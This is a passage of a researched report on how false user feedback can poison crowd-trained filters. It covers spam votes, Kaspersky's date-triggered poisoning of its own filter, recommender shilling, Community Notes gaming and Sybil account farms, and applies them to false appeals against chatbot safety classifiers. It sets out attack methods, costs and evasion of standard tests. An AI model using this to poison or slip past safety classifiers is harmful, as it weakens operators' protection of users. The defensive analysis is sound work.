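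Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and reporters need a score of 0.9 before their votes count. A new account that earned a reward every day would need 22 days to qualify. One false "not spam" vote would then reduce its score from about 0.90 to 0.09, and the account would need another 21 days of rewards to qualify again.

The researchers used these settings in a simulation with 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users reported more often than other users, and 70% of their reports were false. The trusted group excluded all of them, but it also excluded 22% of the honest users. With much looser settings (α of 0.5 and β of 0.1), every honest user got in, but malicious users made up 14% of the group. An operator that wants to be safe from false reports therefore has to lose some honest ones.

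Strict settings did not keep out malicious users who reported correctly most of the time, but these users made up less than 20% of the trusted group as long as they held only a small share of all accounts. Zheleva and colleagues concluded that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless attackers control most of the accounts. Their simulated attackers had to earn trust from the beginning, whereas a spammer who hijacks a trusted reporter's account gets the trust its owner has already earned.

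The system also used trusted reports only to identify spam. A false "not spam" vote reduced the voter's score, but a genuine one did not unblock anything. The researchers also wanted to recognise genuine "not spam" reports, but considered this harder because ordinary users send so few. For a chatbot's safety classifier, recognising genuine reports of this kind matters more than identifying spam did for the filter, because an appeal, like a "not spam" vote, claims that something was wrongly blocked.

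Attenberg and colleagues limited how much each user's votes affect other people's filtering. Their filter scores a message using shared weights, which apply to everyone, plus personal weights for the recipient. If one user's votes conflict with everybody else's, training can adjust that user's personal weights and leave the shared ones mostly alone. A spammer's false votes would then mainly affect the spammer's own inboxes. On 3.2 million emails to 400,000 users of a large email service, the combined filter let through about 30% less spam than one with only shared weights.

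The researchers also simulated malicious users on a public set of emails by giving 20% or 40% of the recipients random labels. With enough memory, the combined filter still did better than the shared one. They argue that random labels are a harder test than consistently false ones, because the personal weights could learn to reverse the latter. This holds for the personal weights, but the experiment is weak evidence about coordinated campaigns. Random votes partly cancel out in the shared weights, whereas thousands of accounts voting for the same spam all push those weights in the same direction.

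### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

A filter can be poisoned even if it takes no votes from users. The security company Kaspersky demonstrated this on DeepQuarantine, a model that holds back suspicious emails so the company's anti-spam system can scan them again later with updated rules. DeepQuarantine learns from the technical headers of emails, labeled with the anti-spam system's own verdicts. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the experiments.

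The simulated attacker wanted the filter to quarantine a rival company's legitimate mail. They would send obvious spam with headers resembling the rival's, and the system would correctly label it as spam. After training on enough of these messages, the model would associate the rival's headers with spam. The goal was to block legitimate mail, not to let spam through, but the experiments are useful here because they tested whether an operator would notice a change that affects only one kind of content.

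The simplest version of the attack worked once poisoned examples made up more than 5% of the training data. For a model trained on 100 million emails, an attacker would have to send over 5 million messages, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. The researchers then added a marker to the headers so that the model would make the error only on a chosen date. This reduced the share needed to 0.1%, or 100,000 messages in the same example.

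Precision and recall hardly changed in any of the experiments, so the poisoned models would have passed the usual tests before release. One likely reason is that the researchers had poisoned the test data in the same proportion as the training data, so the false pattern counted as correct in the test too. This is realistic if an operator draws both from the same stream of mail. The rival's mail would also be a tiny part of the total, so errors on it would barely affect an average. A safety classifier could similarly keep a high overall recall while missing most harmful requests on one topic.

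Kaspersky had more success comparing each new model with the previous one. Standard statistical tests flagged normal updates on large samples and often missed the attack on small ones. The researchers therefore measured how far the whole distribution of scores for legitimate mail shifted between versions, and compared this with the shift after clean updates. This caught the attacks except when the marker was set for a date a year away, because the model behaved normally until then.

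### From mail to chatbot filters

Spammers have bought or hijacked accounts in large numbers, and people who want to loosen a chatbot's filter could do the same. An AI company can group accounts by what they report, as Ramachandran and colleagues did with votes, and look for accounts that keep asking it to unblock the same kind of request.

Email providers and chatbot operators can usually check a report against the content it concerns. Hearn points out that spammers who want to vote their own mail "not spam" have to send it to themselves first, which takes resources. If the provider could not read the mail, spammers could invent reports. A chatbot operator that keeps a record of blocked requests has the same protection, because the attacker must send a request and have it blocked. Each attempt leaves evidence on an account that the company may already be watching.

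Email filters and chatbot classifiers differ most in how many people see the same message. Cloudmark's system relies on spam being "a single message seen by a large number of individuals", so honest recipients can confirm or contradict a report. Usually only one person sees a blocked chatbot request. If that person says the block was wrong, nobody else can disagree, and the operator can't calculate trust from agreement in the same way. The operator could compare reports about similar requests, but a small change in wording can turn a harmless question into a harmful one.

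Agreement among users is weaker evidence about harm than about spam. Hearn says that Gmail avoided arguments over the meaning of spam by defining it as "whatever our users say spam is", so an email that nearly all its recipients want is not spam. But a request for help with a dangerous pathogen is still harmful even if everyone who sends it wants an answer. An AI company therefore needs a standard for its training labels that does not depend on user votes.

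Spammers also expose themselves because they need to reach many people and, as Hearn explains, their links have to lead to a working shop, which gives the filter something to recognise. Someone seeking dangerous information from a chatbot may need only a few answers, so they could benefit from a small change to the filter that would be of little use to a spammer.

AI companies have more time to check reports than mail providers do. According to Hearn, spammers will outrun a mail provider that takes three minutes to update its reputations. Google's abuse address received more than 40 reports a second in 2012, and software reviewed almost all of them. A company that retrains its safety classifier every few weeks doesn't need to act on a report immediately. It can hold back a sudden wave of complaints about one topic until someone who knows the subject has read them.

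## Fake ratings and false reports in other crowd-fed systems

Online shops, fact-checking programs and security databases also learn from public input, some of which is deliberately false. Researchers have measured how few fake users or votes an attacker needs. Email providers rarely disclose such figures. Researchers have also proved that an operator can cap the total damage if it later learns which ratings were right.

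### Invented profiles in recommender systems

A recommender system picks films, books or products that a person might like. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the ratings of people with similar tastes. To predict how much Ana will like a film, the classic version finds the users who have rated it and whose other ratings are most like hers. It averages how far above or below their own average ratings these users rated the film, giving more weight to those most like Ana, and adds the result to her average rating.

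Suppose Ana's ratings average 3.5 out of 5. Two equally similar users, who also average 3.5, each gave the film a 3, so the system predicts that Ana would give it a 3. An attacker then adds two invented users with the same average and apparent tastes, who both give the film a 5. The four ratings now average 4, half a point above the users' usual 3.5, so the prediction rises to 4. If the invented users had given the film a 1, the prediction would have fallen to 2. This attack is called profile injection, or shilling. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about Ana, because a profile with ordinary tastes resembles many real people.

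Van Roy and Yan describe an early case at Amazon in 2002. Someone manipulated the recommendations so that Amazon offered a sex manual for gay men to people who had viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist.

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) measured the effect of fake ratings on a dataset of about a million ratings by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. The researchers added 25, 50 or 100 invented users, or 0.3% to 1.3% of the number of real ones, and tried to promote or demote 22 films. In the more effective version of the attack, the invented users rated all the other films close to their averages, which made them resemble many real users.

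Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations included about 0.6 of the target films on average. With 100 invented users, they included roughly 11, about nineteen times as many. The average prediction error grew by at most 0.023 points on the five-point scale, so an operator watching only that figure could easily have missed the attack, as with Kaspersky's poisoned quarantine filter.

Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote, so Lam and Riedl suggested giving new films some initial ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. Safety classifiers are similarly vulnerable on rarely discussed topics.

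The choice of algorithm also mattered. A version that compares films instead of people predicts Ana's rating from her own ratings of similar films, so fake users can only affect which films count as similar. Even after the strongest promotion attack on this version, the lists contained fewer than one target film on average.

The invented users in this experiment would have been easy to catch because each had rated all 3,404 films. Newer attacks imitate real behaviour more closely. Qiao and Yin (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generated fake profiles with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. On three datasets and five recommender models, these profiles promoted items more strongly than earlier attacks and were harder to detect. Vo and Nguyen (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack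 on Recommender Systems*, had one AI agent coordinate a group of others and adapt the campaign to different recommenders. They also report that their attack promoted items more strongly and was harder to detect, and conclude that defences must deal with whole campaigns as well as single fake profiles.

### The influence limiter

If an operator can't reliably recognise invented users, it can limit what each user can do. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises the influence limiter, an algorithm they published in 2007. The algorithm makes no assumption about how many raters are honest.

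The algorithm keeps an account for each rater, which it updates as follows:

1. When a rater scores an item, the system records how much this changed its prediction for another user, the target.
2. If the target later rates the same item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate. The rater gains credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it.
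3. Before the rater's next score counts, the system scales down its effect so that the most harm it could do is no greater than the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance.

The operator sets the starting allowance at *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage it will tolerate. Each account can do at most *c*/*n* more harm than good, so *n* accounts together can do at most

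*n* × *c*/*n* = *c*.

For example, an operator willing to tolerate 10 units of added prediction error from 1,000 fake accounts would give each new rater an allowance of 0.01. A fake account could build credit by rating honestly and then use it to submit false ratings, but its net damage would still never exceed 0.01.

This protection also makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers know, because their first ratings barely count. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). In the example, *n*/*c* is 100. Preparing for 100,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000 would raise it to 10,000, which only doubles the bound, so the bound grows much more slowly than the number of fakes.

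Resnick and Sami also proved that no other method with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. Someone who rates at random will sometimes be right by luck, so the system needs many ratings to tell random raters from knowledgeable ones, and it has to restrict both until then. To withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, a recommender would therefore have to ignore honest users completely, which would make it useless.

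The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating on a prediction. A false rating can also distort how the system processes later ratings, and Resnick and Sami left that problem open.

### Agreement across divided raters

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple majority vote would favour the larger political camp, so X looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Meta uses the same core method.

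Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the rating model. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generously this user rates compared with others. The two *f* terms place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product is high when the user and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for generosity and shared viewpoint. X normally shows a note only if *i*ₙ is above 0.40.

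A simplified example shows why a large one-sided group gains little. Suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally generous, and half of them have a viewpoint of −0.5 and half +0.5. If the first half rates a note 0 and the second half rates it 1, the model predicts that a rater in the middle would give it 0.5. Subtracting μ leaves a helpfulness of 0.33, which is too low for X to show the note. Another thousand supporters at +0.5 would not change this, because the model attributes their support to their viewpoint. If both halves rate the note 1, its helpfulness is 0.83 and X shows it.

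An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree. The model estimates a user's viewpoint from past ratings, so the attacker can give the accounts different rating histories and then use them all to support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, and the accounts ended up across most of the viewpoint scale.

They then used real data from X to calculate how many extra ratings it would take to get a note displayed. Of the recent notes with below-median helpfulness, 7% needed fewer than ten if the ratings came from accounts with the range of viewpoints reached in the simulation, and 10.7% did if the accounts covered the full range found among real users. None of the notes that X's users had clearly rejected could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating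 one note would cost about $30, mostly for phone plans to verify ten accounts.

These figures apply only to the core model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. A false note that appears will attract more ratings from honest users, who may get it removed. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes, so they know these safeguards in detail but also have an interest in how they look.

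The researchers also helped X add a safeguard. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and it now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If the second score differs too much from the first, X does not display the note. Attackers can still rate any note, but they can't choose whom X asks. According to the researchers' cost model, asking a random 1% of users would force an attacker to control 100 times as many accounts.

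Attackers can also try to keep accurate notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran simulated ratings by 10,750 users through X's published code. Some simulated users deliberately rated helpful notes as unhelpful if the notes leaned towards one side. When about 20% of users did this, X's algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. If honest users were polarised or mostly chose notes from one side, as few as 5% of users acting this way could block 90% of the targeted notes.

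X's algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions. In a second simulation, hostile users rated down every helpful note without coordinating, and this filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters. By then they were influencing the decisions that the filter used to judge them. The same could happen to an AI company that scored users who submit reports by how often they agreed with one another.

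The two studies measure attacks of very different sizes. Fewer than ten accounts may get one borderline note displayed, whereas suppressing a whole viewpoint takes a substantial share of all raters. The larger attack is also easier to notice, because the share of targeted notes that X published fell from about 20% to 1%. But to see that drop, an operator must know which notes belong to the targeted group, and Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint can be too inaccurate to identify them.

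### Votes on phishing sites

PhishTank collects reports of phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Anyone can report a site, and registered users vote on whether it is phishing. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, studied about 200,000 reports from February to September 2007. They found no vote-rigging, but explained why it would be hard to prevent.

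Of the 3,798 people who took part in PhishTank, 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. PhishTank could not limit everyone to a few votes without losing its most useful members, and an attacker could get around such a limit by using many accounts.

Weighting votes by past accuracy, as PhishTank's developers said they did, also gave limited protection. About 97% of the reports were valid, so an account could earn a good record by voting "phishing" every time. Many reports were near-copies from one criminal group, which made correct votes even easier to automate. An attacker could later use that reputation to clear their own site. Appeals to a chatbot company carry a similar risk. If most blocked requests are harmless, someone can build a good record by appealing only obvious mistakes, but that record doesn't show that they can be trusted on difficult cases.

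Stricter rules would have excluded many honest people. If PhishTank had ignored everyone with more than 5% invalid reports, it would have lost 44% of its reporters, though only 5% of the genuine phishing sites.

Moore and Clayton also looked at 161 users who voted mostly on disputed cases. These users voted on the same sites nearly ninety times as often as chance would predict. Moore and Clayton thought it more likely that well-meaning people were making the same mistakes than that they were coordinating. Ramachandran's email study used similar overlaps to find hijacked accounts. An overlap is a good reason to investigate a group of reporters, but it does not prove that they are working together.

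PhishTank corrected some of its errors. Moore and Clayton found 42 reversed decisions, of which 39 had wrongly marked legitimate sites as phishing, including eBay's main site. The original vote had been unanimous in 12 of the 42 cases. Moore and Clayton suggested that PhishTank rely on its moderators alone if it suspected an attack.

### Poisoned files in antivirus databases

Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files through VirusTotal, an online service where anyone can upload a file and see how different antivirus programs classify it. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the incident in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

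Someone used a tool to make many altered versions of one ransomware file, then uploaded them within a short time. Most of these versions would not run, yet several antivirus companies began classifying them as the same ransomware. MITRE concludes that the files poisoned the data used to recognise that family. It lists the attacker as unknown and does not describe any harm to users. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, credits the same McAfee team, so the two entries are not independent evidence.

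The uploader did not need to label anything, because the antivirus companies supplied the labels. The files all had the same compile time (when a program is built), which was one clue that they were not separate discoveries. An operator that counted them separately would have greatly overestimated the evidence.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of tricking rivals' antivirus programs into blocking harmless files. They said Kaspersky altered copies of these files to look malicious and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign, and the allegation remains disputed.

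Whether or not the allegation is true, the method would exploit companies that copy each other's verdicts. If one company wrongly marks a file as malicious and five others copy it, the file appears to have six confirmations, though only one company judged it. An AI company would face the same problem if it trained its classifier on another classifier's verdicts and treated agreement between the two as a second opinion.

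### Mass reporting

In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that used false reports to silence activists and other critics of the government. The network's members sent hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Some also set up fake accounts in a target's name and reported the real account as the impostor.

This clear case of feedback weaponization shows that a reporter can manufacture evidence. A reviewer who compared the two accounts would have found a real resemblance and needed their history to tell which came first. In its announcement, Meta discussed people's accounts and did not say that the reports had changed a classifier. But if an operator trained a classifier on such removals, the targets' ordinary posts could enter the data labeled "harmful".

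### When the truth arrives later

Operators of some of these systems can check a report against something the reporters do not control. A bank can confirm whether a site belongs to it, and an analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer. In a recommender, the target user eventually watches the film and rates it. The operator can then reward people for being right, even if most others disagreed with them at the time. The operator can also give newcomers little influence at first and increase it if their later record justifies it.

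An operator can check only some complaints about a safety classifier this way. If a user says the filter blocked an ordinary lab report, an expert can read the report and decide. But the operator usually can't learn what someone would have done with an answer that the system refused to give, so the closest substitute for a later outcome is a reviewer's judgment under the company's policy. An influence limiter could use that judgment to award credit, but a person who fooled the reviewer would then gain influence from a false correction. The proven limit would still apply to how far accounts could move the classifier away from the reviewers' verdicts, but not to how often those verdicts were wrong.

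People may also disagree about what "harmful" means. PhishTank's moderators argued over whether sites that recruit people to launder stolen money count as phishing. A system that reduces trust in whoever loses a vote on such a question will gradually exclude people who understand the facts but read the rule differently.

Community Notes partly addresses disputes that follow political lines. The moderator feared that communities would flag everything they disagreed with, and X's model is designed to discount that kind of one-sided support. But agreement between political opponents is poor evidence about a dangerous biology question if neither side knows the subject. It can also mislead about hate speech, because a small group may recognise an insult that most people on both sides miss.

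Even with perfect checks, the influence limiter's guarantee would need changes to suit a safety classifier. It limits a rater's net damage across all items, so an account can build up credit on many easy cases and use it to do damage on one. That may well be acceptable in a film recommender, but a hundred correctly unblocked homework questions do not make up for one answer that helps someone build a weapon. An operator would have to weight errors by their possible harm and keep separate credit for the most dangerous topics.

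## Limiting who submits and how much each report counts

An influence limiter needs a record of which reporters were right. Operators without one can use cruder controls, such as counting only a few reports from each account or giving more weight to people who have shown identification. A per-account limit works only if one person can't easily open many accounts.

### One party, many accounts

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed why it is hard to stop one party from posing as many. The paper considers a computer network whose participants know each other only through the messages they exchange. Each honest participant presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present several. A trusted authority can certify that each identity belongs to a different participant. Without such an authority, the network can only require each identity to use up a scarce resource, for example by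 solving a computational puzzle within a time limit.

Requiring each identity to solve a puzzle limits the number of fakes but doesn't eliminate them. If the puzzle is easy enough for the weakest honest computer, an attacker with 100 times its computing power can present 100 identities. The network also has to test all identities at the same time, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect any number of identities. If the network instead admits anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, an attacker who controls *q* members can admit any number of fakes.

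An AI company can act as the authority for its own accounts, but it must identify the person behind each one, and Douceur doesn't explain how. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this in practice requires a manual or in-person check, which may be costly in a large system. The authority must also discover and revoke stolen identities. Many services check much less. OpenAI no longer asks new ChatGPT users for a phone number, according to its page *What does phone verification look like?* Developers still have to verify one to get their first API key, the credential that lets their software call OpenAI's models.

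### A cap of two reports per account

Suppose honest users send an operator 10,000 reports in a month, and none of them sends more than two. An attacker with 100 accounts sends 50 reports from each, or 5,000, which is a third of the total. If the operator counts at most two reports per account, only 200 of the attacker's reports count, about 2% of the new total, and every honest report still counts. The attacker would need 2,500 accounts to get 5,000 reports counted again.

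Bursztein suggests a softer alternative, in which each further report from the same user counts for less. If every report counts half as much as the one before it, one account's reports can never add up to more than two full ones, because

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

The attacker's 100 accounts would again have a total weight of about 200, though an honest user's second report would now count for only half. A slower decline discounts honest users' repeat reports less but also gives the attacker more weight. For example, if an account's *k*th report counts 1/*k*, 50 reports add up to about 4.5 full ones.

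Both methods throw away information from people who report often because they run into many errors. A virologist whose work the filter blocks every day may have 50 valid complaints. The operator can still review all 50 and restore access where appropriate, while applying the cap only to the training labels.

A cap is weakest on rare topics. If only 100 of the 10,000 honest reports concern virology, the 200 reports the attacker can submit under the cap would outnumber them two to one. An operator could also limit how many of each topic's training labels come from user reports.

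### What more accounts cost

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a platform's text-message check. Sellers run farms of SIM cards and can use one card to register at hundreds of platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 at Meta, $0.10 at X and Instagram, and $0.12 at Amazon. Prices also varied by country. A verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo ID.

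The announcement doesn't give a price for ChatGPT or Claude accounts. The table applies two of the other prices to the example with 10,000 honest reports and a cap of two.

| Attacker's accounts | Reports counted | Share of all reports | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2% | $10 | $493 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 9% | $50 | $2,465 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 33% | $250 | $12,325 |
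| 20,000 | 40,000 | 80% | $2,000 | $98,600 |

At ten cents an account, the cap adds only $240 to the attacker's costs, so it would stop a casual abuser but hardly anyone with a serious reason to loosen the filter. The real cost would be somewhat higher, because many purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. The Japanese price would protect only an operator that required Japanese numbers, since an account registered in one country can usually be used in another.

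Attackers have already run thousands of accounts at a single AI company. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic doesn't say that any of these accounts sent false reports, but the operators of such a network could use it to send them at almost no extra cost.

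### Account age and identity checks

An operator can make it harder for attackers to get usable accounts by ignoring reports from new ones. Reddit moderators already judge people partly by their history. One moderator interviewed for *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) looked for accounts that were four or five years old and active all over the site. But many banned users had no such history, and others had deleted it.

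A 30-day waiting period would stop an attacker who wants results this week, but one who plans ahead can open accounts a month early, have software use them for ordinary questions, and then send the false reports. Attackers can also buy accounts that already look reliable. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists one shop that advertised "high trust" Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300, and another that offered TikTok accounts described as having passed China's real-name check.

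The wait also delays reports from honest newcomers, who may be the people the operator most needs to hear from after a launch. Someone who subscribed in June 2026 to try Fable 5 and found that it wouldn't discuss protein would have had to wait until July for their report to count.

Checking identity documents is closer to what Douceur meant by a trusted authority. Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which a contractor called Persona collects and stores. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the forms of ID it doesn't accept, including photocopies, digital driver's licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. A refugee with only temporary papers, or anyone whose only ID is on their phone, can't pass.

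Anthropic also uses the check in a kind of appeal. In June 2026 the Miami Herald reported, citing an Anthropic employee, that the check applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and let them contest the flag. The newspaper noted that the policy is worded more broadly and also mentions routine checks.

If an operator counted only reports from verified people, those who value their anonymity would have to hand over their passport details or leave the error unreported. Someone who asked about an abusive partner or a banned political group may well not report it. The classifier would then keep making mistakes on the topics that people are least willing to discuss under their own names. Giving unverified reports less weight, rather than none, would reduce this problem but give fake reports more influence.

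### Linked accounts and bursts

An operator can also apply its cap to groups of accounts that one party seems to run. Anthropic recognised one of the copying campaigns by identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If the 2,500 accounts in the example used only 50 payment cards, a cap of two reports per card would cut the attacker's reports from 5,000 to 100. Grouping accounts by what they report, as the email researchers did with votes, can reveal links that don't appear in payment records.

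Limiting the number of accounts per internet address can help too. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (2026) describes an AI video service that received more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 addresses over about three years. A limit of two accounts per address would have allowed at most 502 accounts. But attackers can route their traffic through residential proxies so that it appears to come from ordinary homes, and Okta warns that blocking those addresses is risky because real people use them. Students on a university network or colleagues sharing a company card would also look like one party, so the cap for a group should be higher than the cap for one person.

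A sudden burst of reports is another warning sign. Honest users in the example send about 333 reports a day, so 5,000 false ones in one day would raise the total to sixteen times the usual number. Spread over a month, the same 5,000 would add only 167 a day, a 50% rise that the operator might attribute to a new release. The campaign would still stand out if the operator counted reports by topic, because virology normally gets about three a day.

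None of these methods works well against a crowd of real people. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores. If the raters were separate people using their own accounts, no account limit would have stopped them. A check for bursts of ratings could have delayed their effect until someone investigated.

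### Making appeals take more effort

Douceur's scarce resource can also be a person's time. Atreja and colleagues worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a Reddit picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. The moderators felt that banned users could appeal with one careless sentence, while each appeal took moderators a lot of work.

The researchers built a bot, AppealMod, that answered each appeal with a link to a form. The form asked users to copy out the reason for their ban, explain in their own words which rule they had broken, describe what had led to it and say what they would do differently. It also showed them five comments and asked which ones the community should allow. The bot hid a user's messages from the moderators until the user finished the form. The moderators then read the answers and made every decision themselves.

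From April to August 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 880 banned users to either Reddit's usual process or AppealMod when the users appealed. They didn't tell the users about the experiment.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

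Only 30% of the AppealMod group completed the form, although the median time to do so was under five minutes. Moderators had 60% fewer appeals to answer and wrote about as much on each one as before. They also saw fewer insults, because only 5 of the 57 people whose first message was abusive finished the form.

The people who gave up on the form mostly had weaker cases. Atreja and colleagues trained a simple model on 6,543 earlier appeals to estimate, from a user's first message alone, how likely moderators were to lift the ban. The odds of finishing the form were about 40% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in this estimate.

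The difference between 48 and 42 granted appeals could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. By a rough calculation, the form could have reduced successful appeals by as much as half or increased them modestly. The form was only in English, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it discouraged people who speak English as a second language.

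Banned users on r/pics wanted to get back in, so a few minutes' work was worthwhile to them. When a filter wrongly blocks a chatbot request, the user can often rephrase it or accept an answer from the weaker model, so a long form would probably deter more of the honest reports. A long form might work better for account bans, where people have more at stake.

### When AI can write the appeal

AppealMod's forms take a median of about five minutes to fill in, which is a small burden for someone making one appeal. A campaign submitting 5,000 appeals would need about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. However, a language model could fill in the same forms with very little human time.

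Atreja and colleagues chose open-ended questions partly because they assumed regret was harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. That assumption was reasonable in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but it no longer holds. One of the moderators they interviewed had already warned that asking questions becomes less useful once people know which answers work.

Some evidence suggests that fake accounts already use AI to write. The Cambridge announcement mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. This doesn't show how many people would finish a form like AppealMod's today, or how well moderators could tell which of them were insincere.

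Anthropic's ban figures are more recent and concern appeals directly. Users filed about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans in the first half of 2026 and 3.6 in the previous half-year, so the share of banned users who appeal hasn't visibly risen as appeals have become easier to write. But many of the accounts banned in the 2026 surge may have belonged to people or bots who would never appeal, and the figures don't show who wrote the appeals.

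Having to finish a form probably still deters people who are only angry. AI may even make forms fairer by helping honest users who struggle with written English. Against an organised campaign, though, an operator should assume that well-written text takes no effort to produce, and should rely on things that are harder to supply, such as money, documents or physical devices.

### Different filters for verified users

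Some complaints are in effect requests for an exception. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who wants to exploit them, so relabeling the request "harmless" would help both.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that grants access according to a user's identity and record of trust. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's page *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users need Red access to get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra. Some safeguards stay in place at both levels.

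To get access, an individual needs a paid plan, a verified identity and at least one physical security key to sign in with. The key holds a credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to take over the account. Email providers had no such protection when spammers hijacked accounts to vote "not spam". Okta says it hasn't yet seen a sign-up fraud campaign that used passkeys, the type of credential these keys hold, though it sells sign-in software that supports them.

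People with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for its Opus models. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1, that it plans to consider ways to open up access for biology research and cyberdefence.

Programmes like these reduce the need for corrections, because the operator can help a security professional without changing the filter that everyone else uses. When a user complains "I need this for my job", the operator can offer an application form instead of adding a training label. This works only if the operator also keeps verified users' corrections out of the public classifier's training data. Otherwise, the classifier would learn to accept requests from anyone that are acceptable from a vetted security team.

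These programmes leave many people out. Daybreak isn't available to minors or in every region. Support staff can't override a failed verification and don't explain the checks. OpenAI admits that a technical error in its process led it to remove access from some Blue users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Honest researchers who lack the required documents or subscription, or who live in an unsupported country, still face the ordinary filter and have to rely on ordinary appeals.

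### Charging for blocked requests

An attacker who wants to dispute a block first has to get a request blocked, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. It says it does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", which covers much more than false reports. The user pays if one of Fable's classifiers for biology, copying the model or building advanced AI models blocks a request before the model has written anything. Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for requests that other classifiers, including the one for cybersecurity, block at this stage.

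The charge raises the cost of finding out which requests the filter blocks, since an attacker may need thousands of attempts. It probably does less against false reports, because each report needs only one blocked request and a short question uses little text. But an attacker in the example who sends 5,000 reports must still pay for 5,000 blocked requests, and can't save money by using more accounts. The charge is therefore useful alongside a cap, which attackers can get around with more accounts.

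The obvious gap is cybersecurity, which Anthropic doesn't count among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. A classifier that makes more mistakes draws more honest complaints, which makes false ones easier to hide. The exemption therefore removes the charge where a poisoning campaign would be hardest to spot.

Even in the other categories, an honest user pays for a mistaken block, and pays again for the weaker model's answer if they accept the switch. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention refunds for mistaken blocks. Refunding users whose appeals succeed would remove this unfairness, and attackers would still pay for every report that reviewers reject.

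### Suspending people who file unfounded complaints

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text reproduced by Prighter, requires online platforms to suspend the processing of appeals (which it calls complaints) from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn the person first, judge each case individually and limit the suspension to a reasonable period. The same rule covers people who repeatedly send unfounded notices to get other people's content removed.

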